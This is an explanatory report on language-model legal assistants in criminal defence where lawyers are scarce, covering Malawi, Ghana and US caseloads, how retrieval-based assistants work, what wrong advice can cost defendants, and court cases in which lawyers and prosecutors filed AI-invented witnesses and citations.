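# Language-model advice in criminal cases where lawyers are scarce: the risk of error and the testing it calls for

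## Criminal defence, scarce lawyers and assistants that look up the law

In this section, a legal assistant is a computer tool that takes a question in ordinary language, searches a collection of statutes, judgments or guides, and writes an answer. It writes using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that composes answers by predicting likely words. Public defenders (lawyers whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford one), legal aid offices, paralegals, judges and some defendants have begun to use these tools. The case for them is strongest where lawyers are scarce, but a wrong answer there is also less likely to be seen by someone who could correct it, so the quality of the answers matters more than in a well-staffed law firm.

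### From arrest to appeal

If police in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, arrested a man on suspicion of stealing a bicycle, his case would go through roughly the stages below. The stages are similar in Ghana, the United States and most other places whose law descends from England's, though their names and order differ between countries.

The police first question the suspect, who has to decide whether to talk, often within hours and usually before meeting a lawyer. In wealthier systems, a duty lawyer comes to the station or advises by telephone. Elsewhere, the first adviser, if there is one, is a paralegal (a trained helper who is not a lawyer) or a relative.

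The accused can then ask for bail, which is release until trial on conditions such as a sum of money or a relative who guarantees his return. The argument for bail depends on facts that a lawyer would know to collect: a fixed address, a job and no history of missing court. If he is refused bail, he waits for trial in prison, on remand. The prosecutor usually decides the charge. Taking a bicycle may be theft, burglary if he broke into a house for it, or robbery if he pushed the owner, and the maximum sentences differ widely. A defence lawyer, where there is one, can press for a lesser charge.

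Next he pleads guilty or not guilty. A guilty plea gives up the trial, commonly in return for a lighter charge or sentence, and the great majority of convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Malawi is also moving toward plea bargaining. Blavatnik School of Government's *Malawi* (2026), a profile of AI in the country's criminal courts, describes plea-bargaining rules issued in 2026 and a pilot court inside Maula Prison that has tried them out. Advice is probably worth most at this stage, because the prisoner has to weigh an offer against evidence he may not have seen.

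At trial the prosecution must prove its case, and the defence tests it by cross-examining witnesses and objecting to evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. A defendant without a lawyer, called self-represented, does all of this alone. After a conviction, the court hears reasons for a lighter sentence. An appeal to a higher court has a deadline and needs legal grounds, and a complaint that the result was unfair is not enough. Free representation often ends with the trial, which leaves prisoners to draft their own appeals.

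### The right to a lawyer and the supply of lawyers

In the United States the right to a lawyer at the state's expense rests on *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Florida had charged Clarence Earl Gideon with breaking into a pool hall. The judge refused his request for a lawyer because Florida supplied them only in death-penalty cases, so Gideon defended himself and was convicted. The Supreme Court held that states must provide lawyers for poor people charged with serious crimes. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "lawyers in criminal courts are necessities, not luxuries". In 1972 the Court extended the rule to minor offences that result in a jail sentence.

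The international counterpart is Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that binds Malawi, Ghana, the United States and many other countries. It allows anyone facing a criminal charge to defend himself in person or through a lawyer of his choice. If he cannot pay, the state must assign him a lawyer free of charge "in any case where the interests of justice so require". Governments can therefore argue that a minor case, such as the theft of a bicycle, does not require a lawyer. Section 42 of Malawi's constitution has a similar clause.

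Legislatures have often created a right to a state-funded lawyer without providing the money for it. Kenya's 2010 constitution guarantees state-funded counsel, and a Legal Aid Act followed in 2016. But HiiL's *Improving Legal Aid Systems* (2026), which compares four African countries, found that funds have come slowly and that the detailed regulations are still missing. South Africa, which has made more progress, moved from paying private lawyers case by case to employing salaried ones. Its legal aid board is now the country's largest provider of free legal help, mostly in criminal cases.

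Malawi has unusually good figures. *Exploring the opportunities and limitations for artificial intelligence* (Stephens and Nchembi, 2025) reports that the Legal Aid Bureau had 48 lawyers in October 2024 and more than 25,000 active cases, or about 520 per lawyer. Over 300 new clients were arriving every week. The case total goes back to 2015 and does not separate criminal from civil files, so it overstates what a lawyer works on in a given month. Still, some lawyers at the Bureau reported having 170 or more cases within their first few months. In the 2020/21 budget year, the Bureau asked for 2.2 billion kwacha and received about 689 million, less than a third.

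The prosecution is no better staffed. According to Nyasa Times' *Malawi has 32 prosecutors for 22 million people. Clooney wants to help* (2026), the state prosecution service has about one prosecutor for every 690,000 people. When neither side is ready, hearings are postponed and the defendant waits. UNDP's *E-courts revolutionizing justice delivery in Malawi* describes a motorcycle-taxi driver whose motorcycle struck and killed a pedestrian in 2023. He spent more than a year on remand, against a legal limit of 90 days, before a court heard his case by video link. This is a single case, reported by an agency promoting its own video system, and it doesn't show how common such delays are nationally. But Stephens and Nchembi also treat detention past the 90-day limit as a problem worth building software for.

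Ghana has 445 judges and magistrates, one for every 78,651 citizens, according to Tech Labari's *Kwame AI Releases AI Assistant Eskwai Clerk to Improve Judicial Service*. The country's Legal Aid Commission has 190 staff of all kinds, or roughly one for every 184,000 people.

Some places in rich countries have similar numbers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours (minor offences) per public defender in Utah and up to 1,000 clients per defender in parts of Louisiana. These figures are extreme and not new. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so a Louisiana defender with 1,000 clients in a year could give each about two hours. In New Mexico, a court held the chief public defender in contempt after the office, overwhelmed by its caseload, failed to appear in five cases.

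### Short of money, or short of text

"Under-resourced" can mean that a place has too few lawyers and too little money to pay for them or, separately, that a body of law has too little usable text. In the second case, there may be judgments that nobody has digitised, little commentary, and hardly anything in the language the defendants speak.

One lawyer whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed takes public defence cases in Washington State without belonging to an office. The lawyer cannot afford Westlaw, a leading commercial database of American law, and makes do with a free database that comes with state bar membership. Washington's law is about as thoroughly published and indexed as law gets, so the lawyer is limited by money rather than by a lack of published law.

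Stephens and Nchembi found that much of Malawi's case law is still missing from any central digital collection, despite the recent arrival of MalawiLII, a free online law library. Law students told them that the existing databases are incomplete or include irrelevant material from other countries. A service for ordinary Malawians would also have to work in Chichewa as well as English. Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026) describes a new effort, with money from the Gates Foundation, to train models to understand and communicate in Chichewa.

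Lawyers may also lack access to legal texts that exist. Danso (2024), in *Judicial Service uploads 11,710 court judgements, rulings on E-Judgement Platform*, reported that Ghana's courts had put 11,710 judgments and rulings on an electronic platform by July 2024, but only judges and magistrates could use it. A defence lawyer preparing a bail application could not search the rulings that the magistrate could read.

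A grant or a free licence would immediately solve the Washington lawyer's problem. In Malawi, a subscription would not help until somebody had found, scanned, corrected and labelled the judgments.

### How an assistant looks up the law

Such tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the assistant first searches a library of texts and a language model then answers from what the search found. Stephens and Nchembi give "precedents on bail for theft cases" as a query that a Malawian legal aid lawyer might type. Suppose the bicycle suspect finds such a lawyer, who asks the assistant, "My client is accused of stealing a bicycle. He has a fixed address and no record. On what grounds can the magistrate refuse bail?" When everything works, the assistant handles the question as follows.

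1. Long before the question arrives, the developers assemble the library. For Malawi it would hold the constitution, the Criminal Procedure and Evidence Code, the statute with the bail guidelines and as many rulings on bail as they can get. Paper documents go through software that turns scanned images into text. Each document keeps a label with its court, date and section numbers.

2. Software splits the documents into passages, typically of a few hundred words. A forty-page judgment may cover bail on one page only, and a search needs to be able to find that page. Good splitting follows the natural joints of the text, so that a rule and its exception stay together.

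3. A separate model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things receive similar lists, even where the wording differs: "release pending trial" ends up near "bail".

4. The lawyer's question goes through the same conversion, and the retriever (the component that picks passages) compares it with every stored passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, q · p / (|q| |p|), where q and p are the embeddings of question and passage. It comes to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and to 0 when they have nothing in common. With toy embeddings of three numbers, let the question be (0.8, 0.6, 0), a ruling on bail in a theft case (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a passage on sentencing burglars (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the first comparison gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the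 second gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The retriever keeps the best few passages, perhaps ten. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, because embeddings are poor at telling section 42 from section 43.

5. The assistant hands the language model the question and the chosen passages together, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite the passage behind each statement. The model might write that an arrested person has a right to release unless the interests of justice require otherwise, that the main ground for refusal is a likelihood that he will evade trial, and that a fixed address counts in his favour. Each sentence carries a link to the constitution, the guidelines or a ruling.

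The lawyer then opens the links and reads. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, but a grounded answer can still be wrong because the passages may not state the right law. If nothing in the library is relevant to the question, a well-built assistant abstains, which means it tells the user that it cannot answer and refers them to a person who can.

A language model on its own answers from patterns learned in training, and the user cannot see where a statement came from. With RAG, developers can add a new statute to the library without retraining the model, and the lawyer can check the retrieved sources. Neither advantage helps if the library lacks the ruling the lawyer needs.

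### Tools for lawyers and judges

Malawi's own project aims to build such a tool nearly from scratch. It began in September 2024 under the Frontier Tech Hub, which tests new technology for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The developer is Fumba, a Malawian start-up. Over five days in early 2025, Stephens and Nchembi ran six focus groups in Lilongwe and Zomba with more than 50 people: judges and court staff, Legal Aid Bureau staff, practising lawyers, academics and law students. Legal aid staff wanted help with legal research and tracking deadlines. Judges, who have no research clerks, wanted a tool to find and summarise verified Malawian case law without general chatbots' hallucinations (statements of fact or law that no source supports).

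The demand looks real, though the research method favoured finding it. Fumba supported the research and helped to run the sessions. In *Justice Delayed is Justice Denied*, Fumba's Ndalama admits that the team arrived intent on promoting the solution it had already imagined, and only later widened its view to problems such as case management. The published list of participants includes no paralegals and no one who had faced a charge, so the report's claims about those groups are informed guesswork.

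Ndalama also says the team decided to build its own legal database to remedy invented answers, which fits the RAG design. However, the pilot's profile page, Frontier Tech Hub's *AI legal assistant*, describes a tool "trained on Malawian case law and statutes". Training changes the model itself, whereas RAG gives an unchanged model texts to read, so it is hard to tell from the outside which one Malawi will get. The profile page lists no results, and in March 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government recorded that the system had not officially launched.

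According to the same profile, Malawian defence lawyers and prosecutors already use ChatGPT alongside commercial legal research software, and a small group of judges use ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot to summarise files and proofread judgments. For the time being, a Legal Aid Bureau lawyer therefore has to choose between a general-purpose chatbot and the law library. Prosecutors may get better tools before defence lawyers do. In September 2026 the Clooney Foundation for Justice announced that it would place young women lawyers with both the prosecution service and the Legal Aid Bureau. Nyasa Times reported that the computers, case-management system and AI tools go to the prosecutors' unit for gender-based violence and crimes against children. There are good reasons to help that unit, but the people it prosecutes will depend on the same 48 or so lawyers.

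Ghana has moved faster and started with judges. In June 2026 the Judicial Service and Kwame AI, a US-headquartered legal technology company with Ghanaian roots, announced Eskwai Clerk, an assistant for all 445 judges and magistrates. It answers research questions with citations to Ghanaian cases and legislation and reviews documents. It also drafts rulings and judgments, with full human oversight according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. By late October the plan seemed smaller. *Judicial Service partners with Kwame AI to introduce AI tools* (2026) describes access for "selected judicial officers", who have had training. The plan may have been scaled back, or these officers may just be the first to get access.

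A judge's tool affects defendants who never use it, because a magistrate may refuse them bail based on its research. Earlier in 2026, Kwame AI also gave all 190 Legal Aid Commission staff free access to its platform, Tech Labari reported. This narrows the gap that the closed judgment platform had opened, but the defence and the bench may now search the same library. If it lacks a helpful ruling, both could miss it, which weakens the usual safeguard of an opponent or a judge who has read something different.

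American public defenders seem more hesitant. Of the 17 public defence professionals whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed between March 2025 and March 2026, 59% had never used AI for work, and they cited cost, office rules, confidentiality and the quality of the tools. There are exceptions, such as New Jersey's public defenders, who have a search tool. Worldwide, informal use is probably more common than any official programme. In *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations*, Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026) cite a UNESCO survey from late 2023, with responses from judicial professionals in 96 countries. Of those who responded, 44% used ChatGPT at work, but fewer than 10% had received any guidelines. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters found little evidence about how these tools affect trust, efficiency or effectiveness.

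### Tools for paralegals

A lawyer who gets a doubtful answer is trained to question it and can usually check it. A paralegal has less training and fewer ways to check, and passes the answer on to someone who has no legal training and no way to check it. Paralegals are still the obvious users in many countries, because they reach police stations, prisons and villages that lawyers do not. Kenyan law lets accredited paralegals provide legal aid in their own right.

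Developers have so far aimed at civil disputes. J-PAL's *Building Institutions in Your Pocket* describes a Kenyan pilot that adapts a system from the Swedish company Legora for community paralegals and for chiefs who settle land disputes. The researchers want to measure legal knowledge, the quality of documents, compliance with procedure and the course of the disputes, which is more demanding than what most projects plan to measure. In Uganda, the non-profit BarefootLaw trains community leaders as mediators and gives them devices with its AI system, Winnie. According to MIT Solve, the leaders use these devices to connect people to the organisation's lawyers. Because the leaders serve mainly as a link to a lawyer, it matters less whether the AI's own answer is right.

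### Tools for people who face charges

Services that the public uses directly already operate on a large scale, though rarely for criminal defence. South Africa's My AI Lawyer answers questions on WhatsApp for a subscription of 49 to 99 rand a month. *My AI Lawyer broadens access to legal services* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the service had handled over 150,000 questions from more than 30,000 users as of 2023, mainly on labour, civil and family matters. In Tanzania, Dada Wakili ("Sister Lawyer" in Swahili) gives information by WhatsApp and text message on inheritance, land and gender-based violence. *Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2026) reports that Dada Wakili's users value it for learning their rights, keeping records and preparing decisions, but do not describe it as solving their problems. The article relies on research with women in Dar es Salaam by Smart Justice, which Markovich's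 listed co-author runs. Its modest description of the service is believable, though it is not a disinterested review.

BarefootLaw comes closest to criminal work. ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Profile*, an older article about the organisation, describes its volunteer lawyers giving the public instructions for applying for bail and questions for cross-examining witnesses. Winnie launched in 2019 to handle about 100 legal queries a day, according to Devex, a news service on international development. That was before today's chatbots, so Winnie may not have originally been a language model.

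Someone who has just been arrested has less time and more to lose than other users, and cannot easily tell whether a fluent answer is correct. Stephens and Nchembi nevertheless see a public chatbot as one of the promising uses for Malawi, and their first example question is how to apply for bail after an arrest. They propose that it refer complex or urgent cases to a paralegal, a hotline or a legal aid lawyer. The Bureau already receives over 300 new clients a week, so somebody would have to decide which of those referrals a lawyer takes.

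## What wrong advice can cost a defendant and a lawyer

Lawyers, judges and developers all call criminal law "high-stakes", usually without saying what would count against the description. Whether a particular question is high-stakes depends on features that anyone can check:

1. Could a wrong answer put a person in custody or keep them there longer?
2. Does the person have only a short time to act before losing the option for good?
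3. Does acting on the answer give up a right, such as the right to silence or to a trial?
4. Is there an opponent who gains from a mistake and knows how to use it?
5. Is it unlikely that somebody will notice the mistake in time, and hard to reverse its effects?

A critical error is a wrong, missing or misleading answer that could change a defendant's liberty, rights or deadlines. The more of these an error affects, the higher the stakes. A bad answer about what to wear to court will do little harm. But even a simple question about when a hearing starts can lead to a critical error, because if the defendant arrives at two o'clock for a nine o'clock hearing, the magistrate may revoke bail and order an arrest.

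### One wrong answer at five decisions

Suppose the bicycle suspect in Lilongwe asks an assistant on his phone, before the police interview, whether to explain that he only borrowed the bicycle. A plausible answer is yes, because theft requires an intention to keep the thing for good. That is roughly the law in most systems that descend from England's, but the advice may be terrible. He would be admitting that he took the bicycle, which the police might have had trouble proving, and could then dispute only his intention.

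A lawyer could not easily get that admission excluded later, because courts exclude confessions mainly for what the police did. In *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if there was police coercion, which doesn't include bad advice from a phone. The prosecution might also obtain the typed question, since lawyer-client privilege may not cover a chatbot. Advice to say nothing isn't always safe either, because an English jury may draw conclusions from a suspect's silence.

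At the bail hearing, the most likely mistake is that the advice leaves out what the suspect needs to bring. He asks how to get bail, and the answer covers only why he is innocent, so he arrives without proof of his address or a relative to guarantee his return. Of the five decisions, this one is the easiest to repair, because he can usually apply again or go to a higher court, but he can't get back the weeks he spent in detention or the job he lost during them. Detention also affects his next decision, because a remand prisoner who has already served about as long as the likely sentence can often go home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting to be acquitted.

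*Lafler v. Cooper* (2012) shows how bad advice about a plea can lengthen a sentence. Anthony Cooper had shot a woman in Detroit, and she survived. The prosecution offered him a minimum sentence of 51 to 85 months. Cooper turned it down after his lawyer told him the prosecution could not prove intent to kill because the bullets had hit the woman below the waist. That advice was wrong, but it sounds like legal reasoning, and a language model could easily produce it. The jury convicted Cooper, and his minimum sentence was 185 months. The Supreme Court ruled for him and ordered the prosecution to make the offer again, nine years after the shooting. The opposite mistake, pleading guilty to a charge the prosecution could not have proved, is also hard to reverse. Judges often let defendants withdraw a plea before sentencing, but rarely afterwards.

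A plea can have effects that nobody mentions in the courtroom. Suppose that an American prosecutor offers a non-citizen accused of theft a choice between six months in jail and a one-year suspended sentence, which means no jail if he stays out of trouble. Most people would take the suspended sentence, and an assistant that considered only criminal law would probably recommend it. Under federal immigration law, however, a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more is an "aggravated felony", even if the judge suspends all of it, and deportation becomes close to certain. A sentence of 364 days avoids that category. Lawyers also give wrong advice about deportation. Jose Padilla, who had lived lawfully in the United States for more than 40 years, pleaded guilty to a drug charge after his lawyer told him not to worry about deportation because he had been there so long. In *Padilla v. Kentucky*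 (2010), the Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must warn clients of this risk. A defendant can try to reopen the plea, but may have to do so from another country.

Mistakes about deadlines are the hardest to undo. Keith Bowles, an Ohio prisoner convicted of murder, had 14 days to file an appeal under the federal rules. A judge's order mistakenly gave him 17, and he filed on the sixteenth day. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that his appeal was too late to be heard. A prisoner who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's advice could hardly expect more leniency than one who relied on a federal judge's order.

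The deadline can also be tricky to calculate. State prisoners can ask a federal court to review their convictions by petitioning for habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a detention is lawful. They have one year from the day the conviction becomes final, and the clock stops while a properly filed challenge is pending in the state courts. This is easy to misread as a full year after the state courts finish. A prisoner who waits ten months before going to the state court has only about two months left afterwards. In *Lawrence v. Florida* (2007), a man on death row lost his federal review because his lawyer had miscounted, and the Supreme Court held that a lawyer's miscalculation did not justify extending the deadline.

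### The case for a stricter standard

Examples like these support an argument that assistants for criminal cases should meet a stricter standard than legal assistants in general. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more harm a wrong answer does, and the less of that harm anyone can prevent or reverse, the fewer wrong answers a tool may give.
2. Wrong answers in criminal cases often cost people their liberty, or a right they cannot get back.
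3. Often nobody catches these errors in time, especially if the defendant has no lawyer.
4. An assistant for criminal cases must therefore make fewer critical errors than a tool for ordinary legal questions.

If a tool gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, each uncorrected error leads to *h* lost days, and people catch or reverse a share *c* of the errors, the expected loss per question is *e* × *h* × (1 − *c*) days. If a wrong answer about where to collect a charge sheet wastes one day and people catch half of those errors, the expected loss is 0.5*e* days. If a wrong answer about a plea leads to a year in prison and people catch one error in ten, the expected loss is 365 × 0.9 × *e*, or about 329*e* days. The error rate on plea questions would have to be more than 650 times lower for the expected losses to be equal. If the tool got 10% of the charge-sheet questions wrong, it could get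 only about one in 6,600 plea questions wrong.

No lawyer could demonstrate a record like that. These inputs are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give a very large ratio. The first premise therefore implies that the standard should be tighter for pleas, but we can't set the number from that premise alone, because the number also depends on what help the person would have without the tool.

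One objection to the second premise is that criminal law isn't special. A family that misses the deadline to contest an eviction may be homeless within weeks, and a refused asylum seeker may be sent back to people who want to kill them. In the United States, people in immigration court have no right to a publicly funded lawyer, so errors there may be even less likely to come to light. Civil cases can also put someone's liberty at risk. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2025), a woman in an immigration detention centre sought release through a habeas petition. Her lawyer filed a faulty brief, and the judge ordered him to explain why he should not be sanctioned and why the court should not dismiss the petition, so she could have lost it because of his brief.

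This objection refutes the view that only criminal law deserves strict treatment, but it doesn't weaken the case for strictness in criminal law. It implies that asylum and eviction tools should meet a similar standard.

Many criminal charges are petty and end in a fine, which is the other objection to a strict standard. Such a standard would be excessive for a citizen with a minor traffic charge and the money to pay. But people often cannot tell whether the charge they are asking about is petty. In many American courts, paying a ticket by post counts as a guilty plea. A minor theft can lead to deportation, as with the suspended sentence above, and an unpaid fine can lead to jail.

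Both objections suggest that the stakes depend on the question rather than the area of law. If so, developers and testers should sort questions from every area by the five features. But an assistant usually doesn't know the facts that determine the stakes. "What is the usual sentence for shoplifting?" may come from a student or from a non-citizen who has to enter a plea in an hour. Until the assistant finds out which, it is safer to treat any question about a live criminal case as high-stakes, although this means more follow-up questions and more referrals to lawyers who are already short of time.

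### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

In 2025 a New Mexico court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. He then filed a brief that described testimony from people who did not exist, including two police officers.

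Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, reports that the brief included four invented witnesses, attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. Aarons admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law. ChatGPT had a transcript of the trial that the invented testimony was about, so giving the model the right source did not prevent the error.

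On 9 September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. Sandoval still has his appeal. The court struck all the briefs, called for new ones and expects to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term. Sandoval has lost time but, as far as anyone can tell, no arguments. The extra work has gone to the state's overloaded public defenders, one of whom, Kim Chavez Cook, took over the case on 2 September.

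Aarons had not told his client, Sandoval, about the false statements or the contempt proceedings. At the hearing, Aarons said he had spoken only to relatives and had mentioned "a problem with a brief". Sandoval, who had sat through the trial and might have noticed that a supposed witness was never there, therefore had no chance to object.

### Prosecutors' errors in California and Georgia

AI errors by the prosecution can also harm a defendant. The Daily Journal reported that Kyle Kjoller was in jail on a gun charge in Nevada County, a small county in northern California, because he could not make bail. The public defender's office and Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit, filed a habeas petition for him in August 2025. According to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, the district attorney's response cited cases that do not exist and an irrelevant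 provision of the state constitution.

Similar errors appeared in prosecutors' filings in three more cases. According to the Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*, prosecutors were trying to keep disputed evidence in a drug case in one, and opposing mental health diversion, which sends a defendant to treatment instead of trial, in the other two. The district attorney's office admitted in February 2026 that the Kjoller filing had "all the markings" of AI errors.

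The Court of Appeal at first refused to look into sanctions, but in January 2026 the California Supreme Court told it to make the office explain itself. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reported in August that the Court of Appeal had appointed a judge to consider sanctions. Civil Rights Corps says only that the court announced it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence. Under either account, the court had not yet decided whether to punish anyone.

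Madison Maxwell, the prosecutor who oversaw three of the four cases, had joined the office straight from law school in 2024. In a sworn declaration, she said the office urged prosecutors to use AI without providing any policy or training, and that her supervisor would not let her report the errors immediately. She was arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had reason to blame the office. She also said she could not tell which of the errors came from AI and which were her own.

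The Court of Appeal eventually agreed that Kjoller's detention before trial had been unlawful, according to Civil Rights Corps (2026), which represents him. He was later found guilty of several firearms felonies. Nobody has shown that the invented citations lengthened his time in jail. Defence lawyers are more worried about how the errors came to light. A judge noticed odd references in one brief, and the public defender's office and an outside civil rights organisation together found them in another. A self-represented defendant would probably have trusted the prosecutor's citations. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association told CalMatters that a fake case used to justify custody "has serious implications for that defendant and their family".

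In Georgia, invented law ended up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne, whom a jury had convicted of murder, asked for a new trial, saying her lawyer had failed to raise valid arguments about citizen's arrest. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* reports that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, gave the trial court a draft order refusing the request, and the court used it. The draft contained numerous citation errors. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order, sent the case back and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. Payne had to wait while the courts dealt with the errors, and Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the justices complained of being "sidetracked" from the merits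 of her appeal.

In an English assault case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relies on the Guardian. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

### What lawyers pay, and what their clients lose

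Courts usually punish the lawyer modestly. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted American cases in the largest public database of AI errors in court. Of 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a monetary amount. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in a civil case in Oregon. Some of the amounts are the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

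These payments do not compensate the defendant. Aarons's $5,000 goes to a state bar fund for clients in general. The California Court of Appeal fined a criminal defence lawyer named Siddell $1,500 for an invented citation and for misstating other cases, and the money went to the court. Siddell withdrew, and the defendant received a new lawyer.

A client may also lose part of the appeal. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief and removed them, along with the arguments that relied on them. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from (Newsroom America, *The Cat Anomaly #22*, 2026). The client lost those arguments wherever the cases came from. But Damien Charlotin, the researcher who keeps the database, told AFP that some lawyers who make such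 errors still win "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### Counting the errors that courts find

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025. It held 1,345 cases in April 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026, but also a decline in quarterly cases that year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 so far in the fourth. He credits the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Counts for the latest quarters may still rise as more decisions turn up.

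The most exact split comes from Vaquill's count of 12 October 2026, when the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American:

| American entries | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-represented people | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% |

An analysis for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that 90% of the law firms in the database up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms, where lawyers probably have the least help with checking. Self-represented people can also face considerable costs. In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a couple who had relied on invented authorities to pay the other side's legal fees, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

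A split between criminal and civil cases is harder to find, but Vaquill's figures allow a rough upper limit on the criminal share. The most common subjects in the lawyers' entries were contract (135), tort (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). Criminal law was not among them, so it should account for no more than 61 of the 587 entries, or about a tenth, unless many of the 63 entries with no subject are criminal cases. This is not enough to conclude that AI errors in criminal defence are rare.

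A case enters the database only if someone files a document, an opponent or a judge notices the error, the court discusses it in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin notes that the database does not track all fake citations. In July 2025 he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had found.

Most bad advice in criminal cases never reaches the first of these steps. Nobody files a brief when a suspect talks to the police, and a bail hearing may take minutes and leave no written argument. If a defendant turns down a good plea offer because of a chatbot's answer, the court file shows a trial and a sentence. If he accepts a bad one, the file shows an ordinary guilty plea, and the judge is unlikely to have asked where he got his advice. A prisoner who wrongly believes he has ten more months to file a habeas petition files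 nothing until it is too late. Of the five decisions, only appeals and habeas petitions regularly produce documents full of citations.

Even a filed document can do harm when nothing in it is fake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among AI's mistakes. A brief that cites real cases but leaves out the best argument would give a judge no reason to mention AI. The database is good evidence that people file unchecked AI output, but it cannot measure how often AI gives defendants bad advice.

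### When the lawyer was the problem

A defendant who suffers from a lawyer's bad advice can ask a court to overturn the result. In the United States, the test comes from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), and the defendant must prove two things:

1. The lawyer's work was deficient, meaning that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness.
2. The deficiency caused prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

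A reasonable probability can be less than 50%, but it must be enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. To meet the second part, a defendant who pleaded guilty usually has to show a reasonable probability that he would have insisted on a trial.

David Washington, whose case created the test, had pleaded guilty to three murders. His lawyer did little to look for evidence that might have spared him the death penalty, but the Supreme Court ruled against Washington, finding neither deficient work nor prejudice.

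Most defendants who bring such claims also lose, because the test makes them hard to win. Judges strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably, so a lawyer can often defend a bad decision as strategy. If the evidence of guilt is strong, a court can reject the claim without deciding whether the lawyer did a poor job. A defendant whose lawyer cited an invented case may fairly easily show poor work, because competent lawyers check whether a case exists. But the defendant would still have to show that a proper brief might well have won. Sandoval avoided that problem only because the court noticed the false testimony while his appeal was pending and ordered new briefs.

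Proof is another obstacle. Lawyers usually give advice about a plea in private, so the trial record does not contain it. The defendant normally has to raise the claim in a separate proceeding after the first appeal, when the Constitution no longer guarantees a lawyer. A prisoner may therefore have to represent himself while proving that his lawyer failed him, and meet a one-year federal deadline. Someone with a short sentence may be released before a court considers the claim.

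Claims that a lawyer gave wrong advice do succeed when the evidence is unusually good. In *Lee v. United States* (2017), Jae Lee had repeatedly asked his lawyer whether pleading guilty to a drug charge would lead to deportation. The lawyer wrongly said no and later admitted the mistake. Lee had also told the judge at the plea hearing that deportation would affect his decision. The Supreme Court let him undo the plea, about eight years after the charge. Few defendants have a lawyer who admits the mistake and a transcript that shows why it mattered. Suing the lawyer for damages is no easier, since many American states allow it only after the conviction has been overturned.

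Self-represented defendants can't use *Strickland*. In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the Supreme Court recognised a right to conduct one's own defence, but added that people who do so cannot later complain that their own poor work denied them effective counsel. They can still argue that the judge made a legal error or let them give up a lawyer without a proper warning. Neither argument covers bad advice from a chatbot. If Anthony Cooper had been defending himself, and a chatbot had told him that shots below the waist could not prove an intent to kill, he could not have claimed ineffective counsel, and the 185-month minimum would have stood.

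## How an assistant that looks up the law still gets it wrong

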